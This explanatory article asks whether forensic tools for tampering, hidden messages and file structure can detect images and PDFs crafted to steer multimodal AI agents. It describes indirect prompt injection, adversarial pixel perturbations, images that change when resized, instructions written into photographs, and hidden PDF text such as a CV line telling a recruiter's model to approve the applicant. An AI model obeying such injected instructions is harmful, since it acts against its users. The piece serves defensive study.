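# Can document and image forensics detect inputs crafted to manipulate multimodal agents?

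## How images and documents reach an agent, and what forensics examines

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text together as input and answers in text. A multimodal agent is a system built on a VLM that uses tools, such as a browser or an email account, to act in response to images and text. For example, an agent might open an invoice attached to an email and enter the amount in an accounting system, or use a screenshot of a web page to choose where to click. Much of this material comes from strangers, and anyone who can send the email or edit the page can try to craft an image or document that changes what the agent does.

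Researchers were checking photographs for forgery, images for hidden messages, and PDFs for malware long before VLMs existed. An agent's operator could run any of these checks on every incoming file. How much that would help depends on which parts of a file reach the model and what the checks measure.

### From an image file to visual tokens

When an agent receives a screenshot as a PNG file, software first decodes the file into a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. According to *Vision*, Anthropic's developer guide to image input, Claude models receive no metadata from an image, and only the first frame of an animation. OpenAI's documentation likewise states that its models do not process original file names or metadata. Forensic examiners check metadata such as the camera model, the date and the name of the editing program early on. Unless a developer's application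 copies these details into the prompt, they cannot influence these models or help them detect manipulation.

The system then resizes images that are too large for the model. Claude processes an image in patches of 28 × 28 pixels, each of which counts as one visual token, the model's unit of image input. Models on Anthropic's standard tier accept at most 1,568 visual tokens per image. The screenshot exceeds that limit, so the system follows the rule in Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* and shrinks it from 2.07 million pixels to about 1.19 million (1456 × 819), then pads the edges to a multiple of 28. Claude 4.7 and later models have a higher limit and take the same screenshot at full size. OpenAI's newer models use patches of 32 × 32 pixels. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps the original dimensions of all but enormous images, while the older GPT-4o shrinks the shorter side to 768 pixels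 unless set to low detail.

One file can yield several different pixel grids, so a detector may examine a different grid from the one a given model received. When a developer's program returns an oversized screenshot to Claude's computer-use tool, Anthropic's interface rejects it, and the program has to shrink the screenshot itself. The exact pixels the model receives then depend on how that program resamples images.

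*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) directly measures how much resizing can matter. LLaVA-1.5, BakLLaVA and InstructBLIP, three older open models, shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels. When the researchers blurred the full-size picture or added noise to it, the rate at which the models' answers followed the picture hardly changed. When they applied the same levels of blur and noise after the resize, that rate fell to between 0.34 and 0.37 at the strongest blur. A disturbance that is plain in the file can therefore be nearly absent from the resized picture the model receives. But this ordinary blur and noise wasn't designed to survive shrinking, so the result is weak evidence about attacks computed with the resize in mind.

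The resized grid then enters the visual encoder, a neural network that turns each patch into a vector, or list of numbers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. An image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes a grid of 64 × 64 patches, 4,096 in all. The system averages neighbouring patches until 16 × 16 remain, which gives 256 visual tokens, each covering a square of 56 × 56 pixels. A last layer converts these to the vector length that the language model uses for words. Qwen3-VL works similarly, but its encoder accepts images at their own resolution, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A small network, the merger, then compresses each 2 × 2 group of patch vectors into one token.

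From this point on, the model works with vectors, not pixels. A change to the pixels affects the answer only by changing the vectors, and the sizes of the two changes need not be proportional. An attacker looks for small pixel changes that cause large changes in the vectors. A forensic tool measures the change in the pixels but has no access to the change in the vectors.

VLMs also learn to convert pictures of letters into text, a task called optical character recognition (OCR) that was once done by separate software. The Qwen team trained its model to do this with about 30 million samples collected in-house, roughly as many synthetic samples in 29 more languages, and millions of parsed PDFs. Words on a shop sign or in a screenshot can therefore reach the language model without passing through an OCR program or first becoming a text string that a filter could inspect.

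### From a PDF to pages and text

A PDF is a set of commands for drawing a page, such as placing certain characters at a given position in a given font. Software can prepare a PDF for a model either by rendering the page as an image or by extracting the characters and ignoring how they would appear on the page.

The large providers give their models both an image of each page and its text. Anthropic's *PDF support* describes converting each page into an image and supplying the extracted text alongside it. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same pairing for models with vision. According to Google's *Document understanding*, Gemini models scale large pages down to at most 3072 × 3072 pixels and small ones up to 768 × 768, and since Gemini 3 they also receive the text embedded in the file. The model therefore receives an invoice as both a picture of what a person would see and a string of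 characters. The two can differ, because the PDF format doesn't require them to match and extraction software typically collects characters whether or not they show on the page.

The pages of a scanned invoice are images and contain no text characters unless someone has already run OCR on them. Google Cloud's *Document understanding* lists OCR for scanned PDFs as off by default for one Google model, which then has to read the page image. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, uses a separate OCR engine when a model cannot process PDFs itself.

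Some routes give the model only a document's text. OpenAI extracts only text from Word and PowerPoint files. Anthropic tells Claude users that it processes only the text of PDFs with 101 to 1,000 pages. If a model doesn't accept images, OpenRouter strips them and forwards the parsed text. The model then works from a version of the document that no person has looked at, and it has no page image to check the text against.

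### Where instructions and outside content meet

Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, write the agent's next action as

*a = A(S, I, E, C)*

where *S* is the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions; *I* is the image; *E* is external data such as a web page or document; and *C* is the user's command. The user wrote only *C*. But all four go into the same model, and nothing in the formula gives *C* authority over *I* or *E*.

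In indirect prompt injection, a third party exploits this by placing an instruction in content that the model reads while working for its user. *MPIDetector* (2026) credits Greshake and colleagues with the first systematic account of the threat, for text that an application retrieves from outside. The attack is usually compared to SQL injection, in which a database executes text from a web form as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that the comparison does not hold. A database can keep commands and data apart through a standard technique, the parameterised query. A language model only predicts the next token from everything before it, with no built-in distinction between instruction and data. David C therefore thinks developers may never fully fix the vulnerability,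 and advises them to limit what the agent can do.

A few designs keep images out of the text sequence. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which 12 of the language model's 48 layers access visual tokens through cross-attention instead. The image still influences the answer, so this separation is not a security boundary.

Dziemian (2026), of the security company Gray Swan, reports a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 frontier models, and all 13 were vulnerable to some of them. These figures cover agents in general and are weak evidence about images in particular, but they explain why an operator might want to screen files before the model receives them.

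### Four classes of crafted input

The most technical class is the adversarial perturbation, a set of small, computed changes to pixel values that alter a model's output while the picture looks the same to a person. Wang and colleagues write the altered image as *I* + *δ*, under the condition ‖*δ*‖∞ ≤ *ε*, which means that no pixel value may change by more than *ε*, the perturbation budget. With an illustrative budget of 4 grey levels out of 255, a pixel of value 120 could end anywhere from 116 to 124. In their attack, CrossInject, the changes bring the image's vectors close to those of another picture, which depicts the attacker's task. The file then contains a faint pattern spread across the image but no readable instruction. CrossInject raised attack success by at least 26.4% over earlier methods, but it also tampers with the external data and the user's command, so the gain cannot be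 attributed to the pixel changes alone.

Other images show one thing at full size and another when software shrinks them for the model. The attack works because people usually look at the original. Xiao and colleagues published the idea in 2019 as "camouflage attacks", some years before anyone built agents on VLMs.

An attacker can write readable instructions into an image without any computation, relying on the model's ability to read. *Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) presents such an attack, which embeds adversarial text in natural images. A person who looked closely might well notice the words, but nobody is looking when an agent works through hundreds of images an hour.

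The fourth class, hidden text, occurs in documents. It is text that software extracts but a person does not see on the displayed page. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains an invisible line telling the recruiter's model to approve the application.

The four classes do not cover every attack. *TRAP* (Kang, Yeon and Singh, 2025) used an image generator to redraw a picture so that an agent choosing among several candidates would prefer it. The result looks natural and contains no words, and no pixel budget limits the changes because the generator produces the whole image. The paper reports success in every trial against the open models LLaVA-34B, Gemma 3 and Mistral 3.1. It is hard to say what "hidden" would mean here, because the redrawn picture influences the model's choice much as a flattering product photograph influences a shopper's.

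### Three forensic traditions

Tampering forensics uses traces in a file to infer whether, and where, someone altered it after it was captured or issued. A camera leaves patterns in a photograph, such as sensor noise and the blocks of JPEG compression. If a forger pastes in a region from another picture, these patterns break at the region's border or differ inside it. Forensic tools usually output a score for the whole image, a map of suspicious areas, or both.

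Steganalysis detects hidden messages from the statistical disturbance they leave in a file. Its basic quantity is the residual, which is a pixel's value minus a prediction made from its neighbours. If the prediction is 121 and the pixel is 120, the residual is −1. The subtraction removes most of the visible scene and leaves the noise, where a small change is easier to notice. A steganalyst compares statistics over thousands of residuals with those of clean images. Adversarial perturbations are also pixel changes too small to see, but they only have to change the model's behaviour, not carry a message that a recipient can extract.

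File-structure analysis examines how a file is put together, not what the visible page shows. A PDF consists of numbered objects that refer to one another, such as pages, fonts, images, and sometimes scripts and attachments. Malware tends to need unusual objects, such as a script that runs when someone opens the file, and a classifier can learn which arrangements of objects are typical of malicious documents. An instruction to a language model doesn't need unusual objects because an ordinary text object can contain it.

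Tampering forensics and steganalysis work best on the file as it arrived, because decoding discards the metadata and resizing blurs or erases many of the finer traces. But a defender who screens only that file may miss an image that becomes harmful when it is shrunk.

### Altered and manipulative are different properties

A forensic examiner checks whether anyone altered a file, but someone defending an agent needs to know whether the file will steer the model away from what its user wants. Some altered files steer the model this way and some don't, and the same is true of unaltered files.

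| | Leaves the agent on its task | Steers the agent off its task |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody altered the file** | A photograph straight from the camera; an invoice as the supplier issued it | An unedited photograph of a sign that carries an instruction; a CV that its author wrote with hidden text from the start |
| **Someone altered the file** | A portrait with the brightness corrected and a blemish retouched | A photograph with an adversarial perturbation; a picture with an instruction pasted into it |

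Forensic methods naturally apply only to the cases in the bottom row, and the defender cares only about those in the right-hand column, so only one cell is relevant to both.

A tampering detector would be correct to call an unedited photograph of a sign authentic, but an agent might still follow what the sign says. The photograph's sensor noise is intact, its compression history is consistent, and its shadows are right because the sign was really there. Screenshots are a more common example of the same problem. When an agent captures its own screen, the image is necessarily authentic, whatever an attacker has written on the web page.

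Another problem with the CV is that it contained the hidden sentence from the beginning, so an examiner looking for later edits would find none. Comparing the displayed page with the extracted text could still reveal the sentence, but this tests for a mismatch between the two versions, not for tampering.

Harmless alteration is the more common problem. People crop, brighten and retouch images, and messaging services recompress them, so an operator who blocked every altered image would block a good part of ordinary traffic. This is less of a problem for documents that are not normally altered. A bank statement or an identity card should not contain a pasted region, so a tampering alarm on one is worth checking even if the forger meant to deceive only a human clerk.

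Even the right-hand column is less clear-cut than the table suggests. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, study agents that drive vehicles, handle objects or edit images, and compare three scenes with the same two words, "TURN RIGHT". In the first, the sign leads the vehicle around a roadblock. In the second, it is irrelevant to the vehicle's route, and in the third, an attacker has placed it to send the vehicle over a cliff. A good agent should obey the first sign and ignore the other two. They therefore sort signs by the consequences of following them rather than by their appearance, since the pixels don't show who put the sign there or why. An agent that filters out all such text misses real warnings, and they found that six existing defences lost much of their usefulness in this way. Their own defence, which uses several cooperating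 models to judge whether a sign fits the situation, preserved more than 95% of the helpful cues and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%.

This seems to be the strongest reason to doubt that any purely forensic test could settle the defender's question. Whether "TURN RIGHT" is an attack depends on the road, the task and the user, and none of these is in the file. The argument is weaker for the other classes. Few honest senders have a reason to compute an adversarial perturbation or build an image that becomes a different one when scaled down, so a trace of either technique is close to evidence of intent. Whether detectors can find those traces reliably is still an open question.

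### Measuring a detector

Two rates describe the performance of a detector that either flags a file or lets it pass. The true positive rate is the share of attack inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Both rates depend on what counts as an attack.

Suppose an agent receives 100 images. Ten would steer it, of which six are edited pictures and four are unedited photographs of signs. The other 90 are harmless, but their owners have retouched 30 of them. A flawless tampering detector would flag exactly the 36 edited images, giving it a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for edits. As an attack detector, it would catch 6 of the 10 attacks, a true positive rate of 60%, and flag 30 of the 90 harmless images, a false positive rate of 33%, so five of every six alarms would be false. A published accuracy figure for tampering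 detection therefore does not measure how well the detector would defend an agent, even when the figure is sound.

Most detectors give a score, and the operator picks the threshold above which to raise an alarm. Suppose three attack images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches two of the three attacks and wrongly flags one of the four harmless images. At 0.65, it still catches two attacks and flags no harmless images. At 0.35, it catches all three attacks but wrongly flags the harmless image that scored 0.6.

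AUROC summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attack input higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The example has 3 × 4 = 12 pairs of an attack and a harmless image. The attacks that scored 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all four harmless images, and the attack that scored 0.4 scores higher than three of them. The attack therefore scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 0.92. AUROC can also be calculated for the flawless tampering detector, which outputs only yes or no, by counting each tie as half a pair. Its AUROC is 1.0 for edits and about 0.63 for attacks.

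A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless in practice. An agent that handles thousands of harmless files a day needs a false positive rate well below 1%, and that narrow range contributes very little to AUROC. At such a low rate, one detector may catch most attacks while another with the same AUROC catches almost none.

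## Detecting edited photographs and scanned documents

Tampering detectors check for different patterns left by cameras and software, and some require an examiner to know more than others do about where the picture came from.

### Sensor noise fingerprints

The pixels of a camera sensor don't all respond equally to light. One may read 1% too high in every photograph and its neighbour half a percent too low. The pattern of these errors, called photo-response non-uniformity, differs even between two phones of the same model, so it can help identify the camera that took a photograph.

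To estimate the fingerprint *K*, an examiner collects photographs from the camera, runs a denoising filter *F* on each photograph *I*, and keeps the residual:

*W* = *I* − *F*(*I*) = *aIK* + *Θ*

The factor *a* depends on the scene, and *Θ* is random noise. Because the fingerprint multiplies the brightness, a pixel that reads 1% high gains 2 grey levels at a brightness of 200 but half a level at 50. The random noise changes with every shot, so combining many residuals mostly cancels it and leaves *K*. Farid (2015) writes in *Photo Forensics* that a reliable estimate needs 10 to 20 images. He estimated an iPhone's fingerprint from 20 pictures of plain scenes such as the sky or a blank wall.

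The examiner then computes the residual of the questioned photograph and correlates it with *IK*, one window at a time. The correlation is small but positive in genuine areas and drops to about zero in a region pasted from another picture. Lukas, Fridrich and Goljan proposed this test in 2006 for cases where the examiner has the camera, or at least other images from it.

The signal is so weak that the examiner must average over a large window, and *Guided Filtering for PRNU-Based Localization* points out that this hides small forgeries. As a rough calculation, suppose the correlation in genuine areas is 0.05. Between *n* unrelated pixels, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√*n*. For a window of 128 × 128 pixels that is 0.008, so 0.05 stands out clearly. For a window of 16 × 16 pixels it is 0.06, so the fingerprint can't be distinguished from noise. A line of small text pasted into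 a photograph might be only 16 pixels high.

Processing also weakens the match. *Empirical Evaluation of PRNU Fingerprint Variation for Mismatched Imaging Pipelines* (2020) found that the correlation between fingerprints estimated from the same images fell by 62% on average when different software had processed the images. Recent smartphones make matching even harder because their heavy processing adds patterns that are not unique to one phone.

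An agent's operator rarely has 20 reference photographs from a stranger's camera. The test makes more sense when the operator knows the device, for instance in a company app that accepts only photographs taken in it.

### Colour-filter interpolation

Most camera sensors measure only one colour per pixel, through a mosaic of red, green and blue filters. Camera software fills in the other two colours from neighbouring pixels. If the four neighbours have green values of 100, 104, 98 and 102, simple interpolation gives the pixel between them a green value of 101. Real cameras use more elaborate formulas, but interpolated values are still easier to predict from their neighbours than measured values are. The two kinds of value alternate in a fixed pattern, so a detector predicts every pixel from its neighbours and checks whether the errors follow that pattern. Resizing or smoothing a region, or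 pasting it at a different offset, usually disrupts the pattern.

Ordinary compression and resizing damage this pattern too. *TruFor* (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) tested one such detector, AdaCFA, on seven sets of edited and genuine photographs, and its AUROC for whole images was 0.500 on all of them. A result exactly at chance on all seven sets probably also reflects the scoring method. The paper used the highest value in AdaCFA's map as each image's score, and that value may have been the same for every image. The maps were also poor, with an average F1 of 0.206, the lowest of 14 methods. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged pixels that were really altered, with recall, the share of altered pixels that the detector flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

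### Repeated JPEG compression

JPEG divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from flat to finely striped. The amount of each pattern is a coefficient, *C*. The encoder divides it by a step size, *Q*, and rounds the result:

*q* = round(*C* / *Q*)

The file stores *q*, and the decoder later restores the coefficient as *q* × *Q*. Larger steps make smaller files and lose more detail.

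Suppose someone saves a photograph with a step of 6 for one of the wave patterns, opens it in an editor, and saves it again with a step of 2. The table shows four coefficients after each of these saves and, for comparison, after a single save at step 2.

| Original coefficient | Restored after step 6 | Stored number after step 6, then step 2 | Stored number after step 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
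| 10.1 | 12 | 6 | 5 |
| 13.4 | 12 | 6 | 7 |
| 16.9 | 18 | 9 | 8 |

After the first save, every coefficient is a multiple of 6. The second save halves the coefficients, so the stored numbers are multiples of 3, and their histogram has empty bins between 0, 3, 6, 9 and so on. The editor rounds the pixels to whole grey levels between the two saves, but this typically shifts a coefficient by only about 0.3, and it would take a shift of 1 to reach another bin. A region pasted from a picture that was never a JPEG fills all the bins. The detector estimates which of the two histograms each block's coefficients fit.

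A pasted region that was already JPEG-compressed usually differs from the rest of the image too, because its old 8 × 8 grid can sit at any of 64 offsets from the new one, and the grids line up at only one of them.

The order of the steps matters because a coarse final save can erase the evidence of a finer one before it. If the first save uses a step of 2 and the second a step of 6, restored values of 4, 6 and 8 all go into bin 1, and 10, 12 and 14 into bin 2. Every bin fills, so no gaps appear.

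Guillaro and colleagues tested ADQ, a detector based on JPEG traces. Its AUROC was 0.816 on the CASIA photographs and 0.736 on the VIPP set, but 0.500 on the Columbia set, whose photographs are uncompressed. Its average over all seven sets was only 0.585.

### Copied regions

A forger may cover or duplicate an object by pasting in a piece of the same picture. The noise and compression history of the pasted piece can then match its surroundings quite well, so copy-move detectors search the picture for regions that match each other. They describe each small block by a short list of numbers and look for blocks with nearly equal lists. A picture of 1000 × 1000 pixels contains 970,225 overlapping blocks of 16 × 16 pixels, too many to compare every pair, so the software sorts the lists and compares only those that end up close together. A single match is weak evidence, but if hundreds of adjacent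 blocks all match blocks 200 pixels to their right and 40 pixels down, someone has probably copied that region. Other detectors match distinctive points instead of blocks, which also works after the forger has rotated or enlarged the copy.

Unedited images also contain repeated elements, such as rows of windows or printed letters. The Coverage benchmark tests whether detectors can distinguish copied objects from genuine ones that resemble them. TruFor, a more general detector, reached an AUROC of 0.770 on Coverage, compared with 0.984 on DSO-1, a dataset whose forgeries add people to photographs.

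### TruFor

TruFor looks for edited regions in a photograph without knowing which camera took it or having reference photographs from that camera. Guillaro and colleagues first trained a network called Noiseprint++ on 24,757 unaltered photographs from 1,475 camera models. They cut these into patches of 64 × 64 pixels and gave each patch one of 512 editing histories, combinations of resizing, compression, and changes in brightness or contrast. The network learned to output similar noise patterns for patches with the same camera model, position and editing history, and different patterns otherwise. In a new photograph, a region is suspicious if its pattern differs from the rest.

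A second network takes the photograph and its noise pattern as input. It outputs an anomaly map, which marks regions that may be forged, and a confidence map, which estimates how reliable each part of the anomaly map is. A small classifier combines four summary numbers from each map into one integrity score for the whole image.

The model includes a confidence map because genuine photographs also contain odd-looking patches. Using the highest value in the anomaly map as the score gave an AUROC of 0.974 but an accuracy of 0.505, close to chance, because the threshold was poorly set. The full classifier raised accuracy to 0.905 on the same images.

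Across the seven public test sets, TruFor's average AUROC was 0.857, and its accuracy, averaged over edited and genuine images, was 0.781. The runner-up, CAT-Net v2, scored 0.797 and 0.649. TruFor's results are good for the field but not good enough for an automatic filter. If it misclassified edited and genuine images at the same rate, it would flag about 22 of every 100 genuine photographs.

### Altered text in scans

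Changing one digit in a scanned invoice may affect only a few dozen pixels, and the blank paper around it has little texture that could show traces of the edit. Early detectors identified the printer or compared the page with a template. According to *TextSleuth* (2024), these methods worked only on scans, not on photographed pages. In 2023, Qu and colleagues released DocTamper, a set of 170,000 automatically altered document images, and a detector called DTD.

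DTD has one branch for the visible page and another for the JPEG coefficients and step sizes. A decoder combines their outputs into a map of the probability that each pixel was tampered with. *Visual Text Meets Low-level Vision* (2024) describes the decoder as designed to exploit information at several scales. DTD works well on pages like those it was trained on, but when *ForensicHub* (2025) trained it on DocTamper and tested it on four other document collections, its F1 fell from 0.743 to 0.247. Detectors that use JPEG coefficients did best on DocTamper's own test pages, while PSCC-Net, which analyses spatial patterns, did best on the other collections. The JPEG traces apparently came partly from how DocTamper's makers produced their forgeries.

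Dhouib, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Document Tampering Localization with Multi-Level Discrepancy Features and Unified DCT-Quantization Embedding* that software for generating training forgeries uses a limited set of fonts and blending methods, and that a detector can learn those instead of the inconsistency between a forged word and its surroundings. Their detector, DiffNet, passes its internal features through filters whose weights add up to zero, so a uniform area gives an output of zero and only differences between a spot and its neighbourhood remain.

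| Detector | DocTamper's own test pages | Four other collections | Forgeries made by people: altered pixels | Forgeries made by people: whole images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (2023) | 0.743 | 0.247 | 0.132 | 0.525 |
| FFDN (2024) | 0.813 | 0.301 | 0.270 | 0.623 |
| ADCD-Net (2025) | – | 0.450 | 0.174 | 0.604 |
| DiffNet (2026) | – | 0.515 | 0.304 | 0.640 |

All the figures are F1 scores. The first column comes from *ForensicHub*. The others come from Dhouib and colleagues, who trained the detectors for the last two columns on a different set of synthetic forgeries.

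DiffNet is clearly the best of these but still weak against human forgers. On RTM, one of the harder collections, its whole-image precision was 0.506 and its recall 0.552, so about half its alarms were false and it missed nearly half the forgeries. Dhouib and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to carefully touched-up edits on blank background. They add that high precision is difficult because most of the material is unaltered. An agent's inbox would contain an even larger share of unaltered pages.

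### VLMs as forensic examiners

Researchers have also trained VLMs to judge whether a picture is forged and to explain their verdicts. This is difficult because VLMs learn to describe scenes, and the traces above are invisible in the scene. *Rethinking VLMs for Image Forgery Detection and Localization* (2026) argues that a VLM's general knowledge is unlikely to help much, since its original training contains no concept of forgery. The paper proposes training a separate detector first, then giving the detector's map to the VLM, which writes the explanation.

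Other systems let the VLM run forensic tools. *Code-in-the-Loop Forensics* (2025) lets it choose from 12 low-level methods. *ForgeryVCR* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, three tools: error level analysis, which highlights differences in compression; Noiseprint++; and a Fourier transform, which exposes the grid-like marks of resizing. The tools return images, and the model can also zoom in on a suspicious region before it decides.

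The tools raised average accuracy across eight test sets from 0.756 to 0.826. Asking the model to reason in words without tools lowered accuracy to 0.722, which suggests that the written explanations were partly invented. With a ninth test set added, bringing the total to 25,588 images, ForgeryVCR reached 0.824, compared with 0.749 for TruFor and, among earlier forensic VLMs, 0.579 for FakeShield and 0.572 for SIDA.

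The comparison with TruFor is probably unfair. TruFor's accuracy on DSO-1 is 0.930 in its own paper but 0.630 in this comparison. Wang and colleagues retrained every detector on their own data, and for detectors that output maps, they counted an image as forged if a single pixel crossed the threshold. Under that rule, three other detectors flagged nearly every image. ForgeryVCR's maps are rough, with the overlap between the marked and altered areas averaging only about a third of the two areas combined.

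Forensic VLMs, like the document detectors, lose accuracy on unfamiliar material. *OmniVL-Guard Pro* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.67% accuracy on images from the collections used to train its system and 67.48% on images from CASIA2.0, which was not used in training. Two specialised image detectors in the same comparison fell from around 90% to around 50%.

### The four classes of crafted input

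Nobody seems to have published a test of TruFor, DTD or any other standard tampering detector on images crafted to steer a VLM, so the table below is based on reasoning about how each trace works.

| Trace | Adversarial perturbation | Image that changes when resized | Instruction pasted into a photograph | Hidden text in a PDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Weaker match everywhere | Weaker match everywhere | Missing at the text, if the area is large enough | No trace |
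| Colour interpolation | Disturbed everywhere | Disturbed everywhere | Broken at the text, unless compression has erased the pattern | No trace |
| Repeated JPEG compression | Histogram gaps fill everywhere | Histogram gaps fill everywhere | Different history at the text | No trace |
| Copied regions | No trace | No trace | No trace, except repeated letters | No trace |
| TruFor's anomaly map | Probably little | Probably little | Probably a clear mark | No trace |

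Most adversarial perturbations cover the whole image and leave no clean region for comparison. In the photograph first saved with steps of 6, a perturbation that moves each pixel up or down by 4 grey levels typically moves a JPEG coefficient by about 4 as well, which is enough to push it out of its bin. The gaps fill in every block, and the picture then looks as if it had never been compressed before, as many harmless pictures do. TruFor has a similar problem because it was trained to treat patches with the same editing history as alike, and a perturbation is roughly one more edit that all patches share. It should do better against an attack confined to one part of the picture.

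The camera's sensor fingerprint gets around this because it is a reference from outside the picture. *SPN dash* (Nixon, Mao and colleagues, 2018), the closest study to the missing experiment, checked whether the sensor noise in submitted images was intact. It detected adversarial noise with up to 94% accuracy in images of 256 × 256 pixels, and tolerated rescaling and a little compression. A follow-up, *FCDM* (2020), replaced the yes-or-no answer with a confidence level. Both defended neural networks that predate agents built on VLMs, but they are still the best evidence that a tampering trace can reveal a perturbation, at least where the operator knows the camera. Adversarial noise can also mislead the forensic network itself, which is why *ForensicsSAM* (2025) handles adversarial images separately.

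An image built to change when resized contains alterations spread across the full-size picture. If the detector receives only the shrunken version, most of the evidence of them is gone.

An instruction pasted into a photograph, as in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, is the best case for tampering forensics because it is a local edit, much like the ones TruFor and DTD were trained to find. Letters drawn by software carry no sensor noise and have no earlier compression history. The same is true of the captions, watermarks, date stamps and price labels on millions of harmless pictures. A detector can therefore show the operator where text was added, but the operator needs another way to read the text and judge it.

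A detector that examines pixels cannot find hidden text in a PDF because the text does not change the displayed page. TruFor also cannot detect the redrawn pictures of the TRAP attack because, according to Guillaro and colleagues, it cannot detect fully generated images.

### Screenshots and recompressed uploads

A screenshot has no sensor noise or colour-filter pattern of its own, because no camera took it. It often combines product photographs that have different compression histories with text that the browser drew, so a detector of local inconsistencies could flag many parts of a harmless page. The same letter also appears in identical pixels dozens of times, which is the kind of repetition a copy-move detector is designed to find. Yet the browser draws an attacker's sentence in the same way as all the others. *SnapGuard* (2026) applies a low-level image statistic to screenshots, comparing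 the smoothness of a page's brightness gradients with that of harmless pages, but it does not try to establish whether anyone edited the image.

Photographs lose traces of editing on the way to the agent because social networks shrink and recompress every upload. Guillaro and colleagues found that TruFor's F1 for altered pixels in the DSO-1 photographs was 0.930 before upload, 0.685 after an upload to Facebook and 0.465 after one to WhatsApp. The score hardly changed on the CASIA photographs, possibly because they are small enough not to be resized.

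Resizing and compression also make TruFor worse at judging whether an image has been edited at all. On another set, resizing alone lowered its AUROC only from 0.996 to 0.949, but resizing followed by compression lowered it to 0.740, and accuracy fell from 0.905 to 0.675. Screening a file exactly as it arrived can't recover traces that WhatsApp has already removed.

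## Detecting pixel perturbations by steganalysis

A hidden message, like an adversarial perturbation, can spread across a whole picture and leave no untouched region for comparison. Steganalysts therefore compare the picture's noise with the noise typical of clean pictures.

### Perturbations and hidden messages

A simple way to hide a message in an image is to write it into the last binary digit of the pixel values. A pixel of 120 stays at 120 to record a 0 and becomes 121 to record a 1. Nobody can see the difference. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, and thousands of small changes unrelated to the scene make them slightly less similar. An adversarial perturbation has the same effect. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors called adversarial examples "a sort of accidental steganography", and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran steganalysis software on them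 in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*.

Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Examples* that someone who hides a message in a picture designs the changes so that the altered picture passes for a clean one. In the attacks they study, the attacker instead wants a classifier, a network that sorts pictures into categories, to put, say, a handwritten 3 among the 8s. The attacker can't influence what real 3s and 8s look like and only has to push the picture across the network's boundary between them, so ordinary attacks aren't designed to keep the noise normal. A larger perturbation budget lets the attacker push the picture further across the boundary, which helps against networks that resist small perturbations but also leaves stronger traces.

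The defender has this advantage only for as long as attackers ignore detectors.

### Predicting a pixel from its neighbours

Schöttle and colleagues adapted one of the earliest steganalysis methods. It predicts each pixel from the eight around it:

*x̂* = ½ (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*) − ¼ (*e* + *f* + *g* + *h*)

Here *a* to *d* are the neighbours above, below, left and right, and *e* to *h* are the diagonal ones. If *a* to *d* add up to 480 and *e* to *h* to 484, the prediction is 240 − 121 = 119. A pixel of 127 then has a residual of 8.

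The score for the whole image is a weighted average of the residuals over all *n* pixels:

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ), with *w*ᵢ proportional to 1/(5 + *σ*ᵢ²)

The variance *σ*ᵢ² measures how much the neighbours of pixel *i* differ from one another. Prediction works well in a clear sky but badly in gravel, where a residual of 8 is not unusual, so the formula gives less weight to residuals in busy areas. A change of 8 grey levels adds 8/5 = 1.6 to the pixel's own term in a perfectly flat area, but only 8/100 = 0.08 where the local variance is 95.

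As printed, the formula can miss a changed pixel because it keeps the signs of the residuals. Raising a pixel by 8 raises its own residual by 8, lowers those of its four side neighbours by 4 each, and raises those of its four diagonal neighbours by 2 each. If all nine pixels have the same weight, these changes cancel, so the score can respond only where the weights differ or at the edge of the image. The experiments may have averaged the absolute values of the residuals, which would avoid the problem.

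The test images came from MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Schöttle and colleagues set the alarm threshold at the highest score among 50,000 clean training images, and the detector raised no false alarms on the clean test images. They attacked an ordinary classifier and one that had undergone adversarial retraining, which is training on attacked images to make a classifier resist them.

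| Perturbation budget | In grey levels | Caught, ordinary classifier | Caught, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 13 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 53% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 98% | 0.1% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 100% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 102 | 100% | 85% |

The attacks on the retrained classifier are harder to detect because they change more pixels and change them more uniformly. If a pixel and all its neighbours rise by 8, the value predicted from the neighbours also rises by 8, so the residual stays the same. The detector therefore misses any change that varies slowly across the picture.

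Retraining and detection complement each other. The retrained classifier still reads most digits correctly at perturbation budgets up to about 0.3, and the detector catches larger perturbations. With both, accuracy was at least 96% at every budget.

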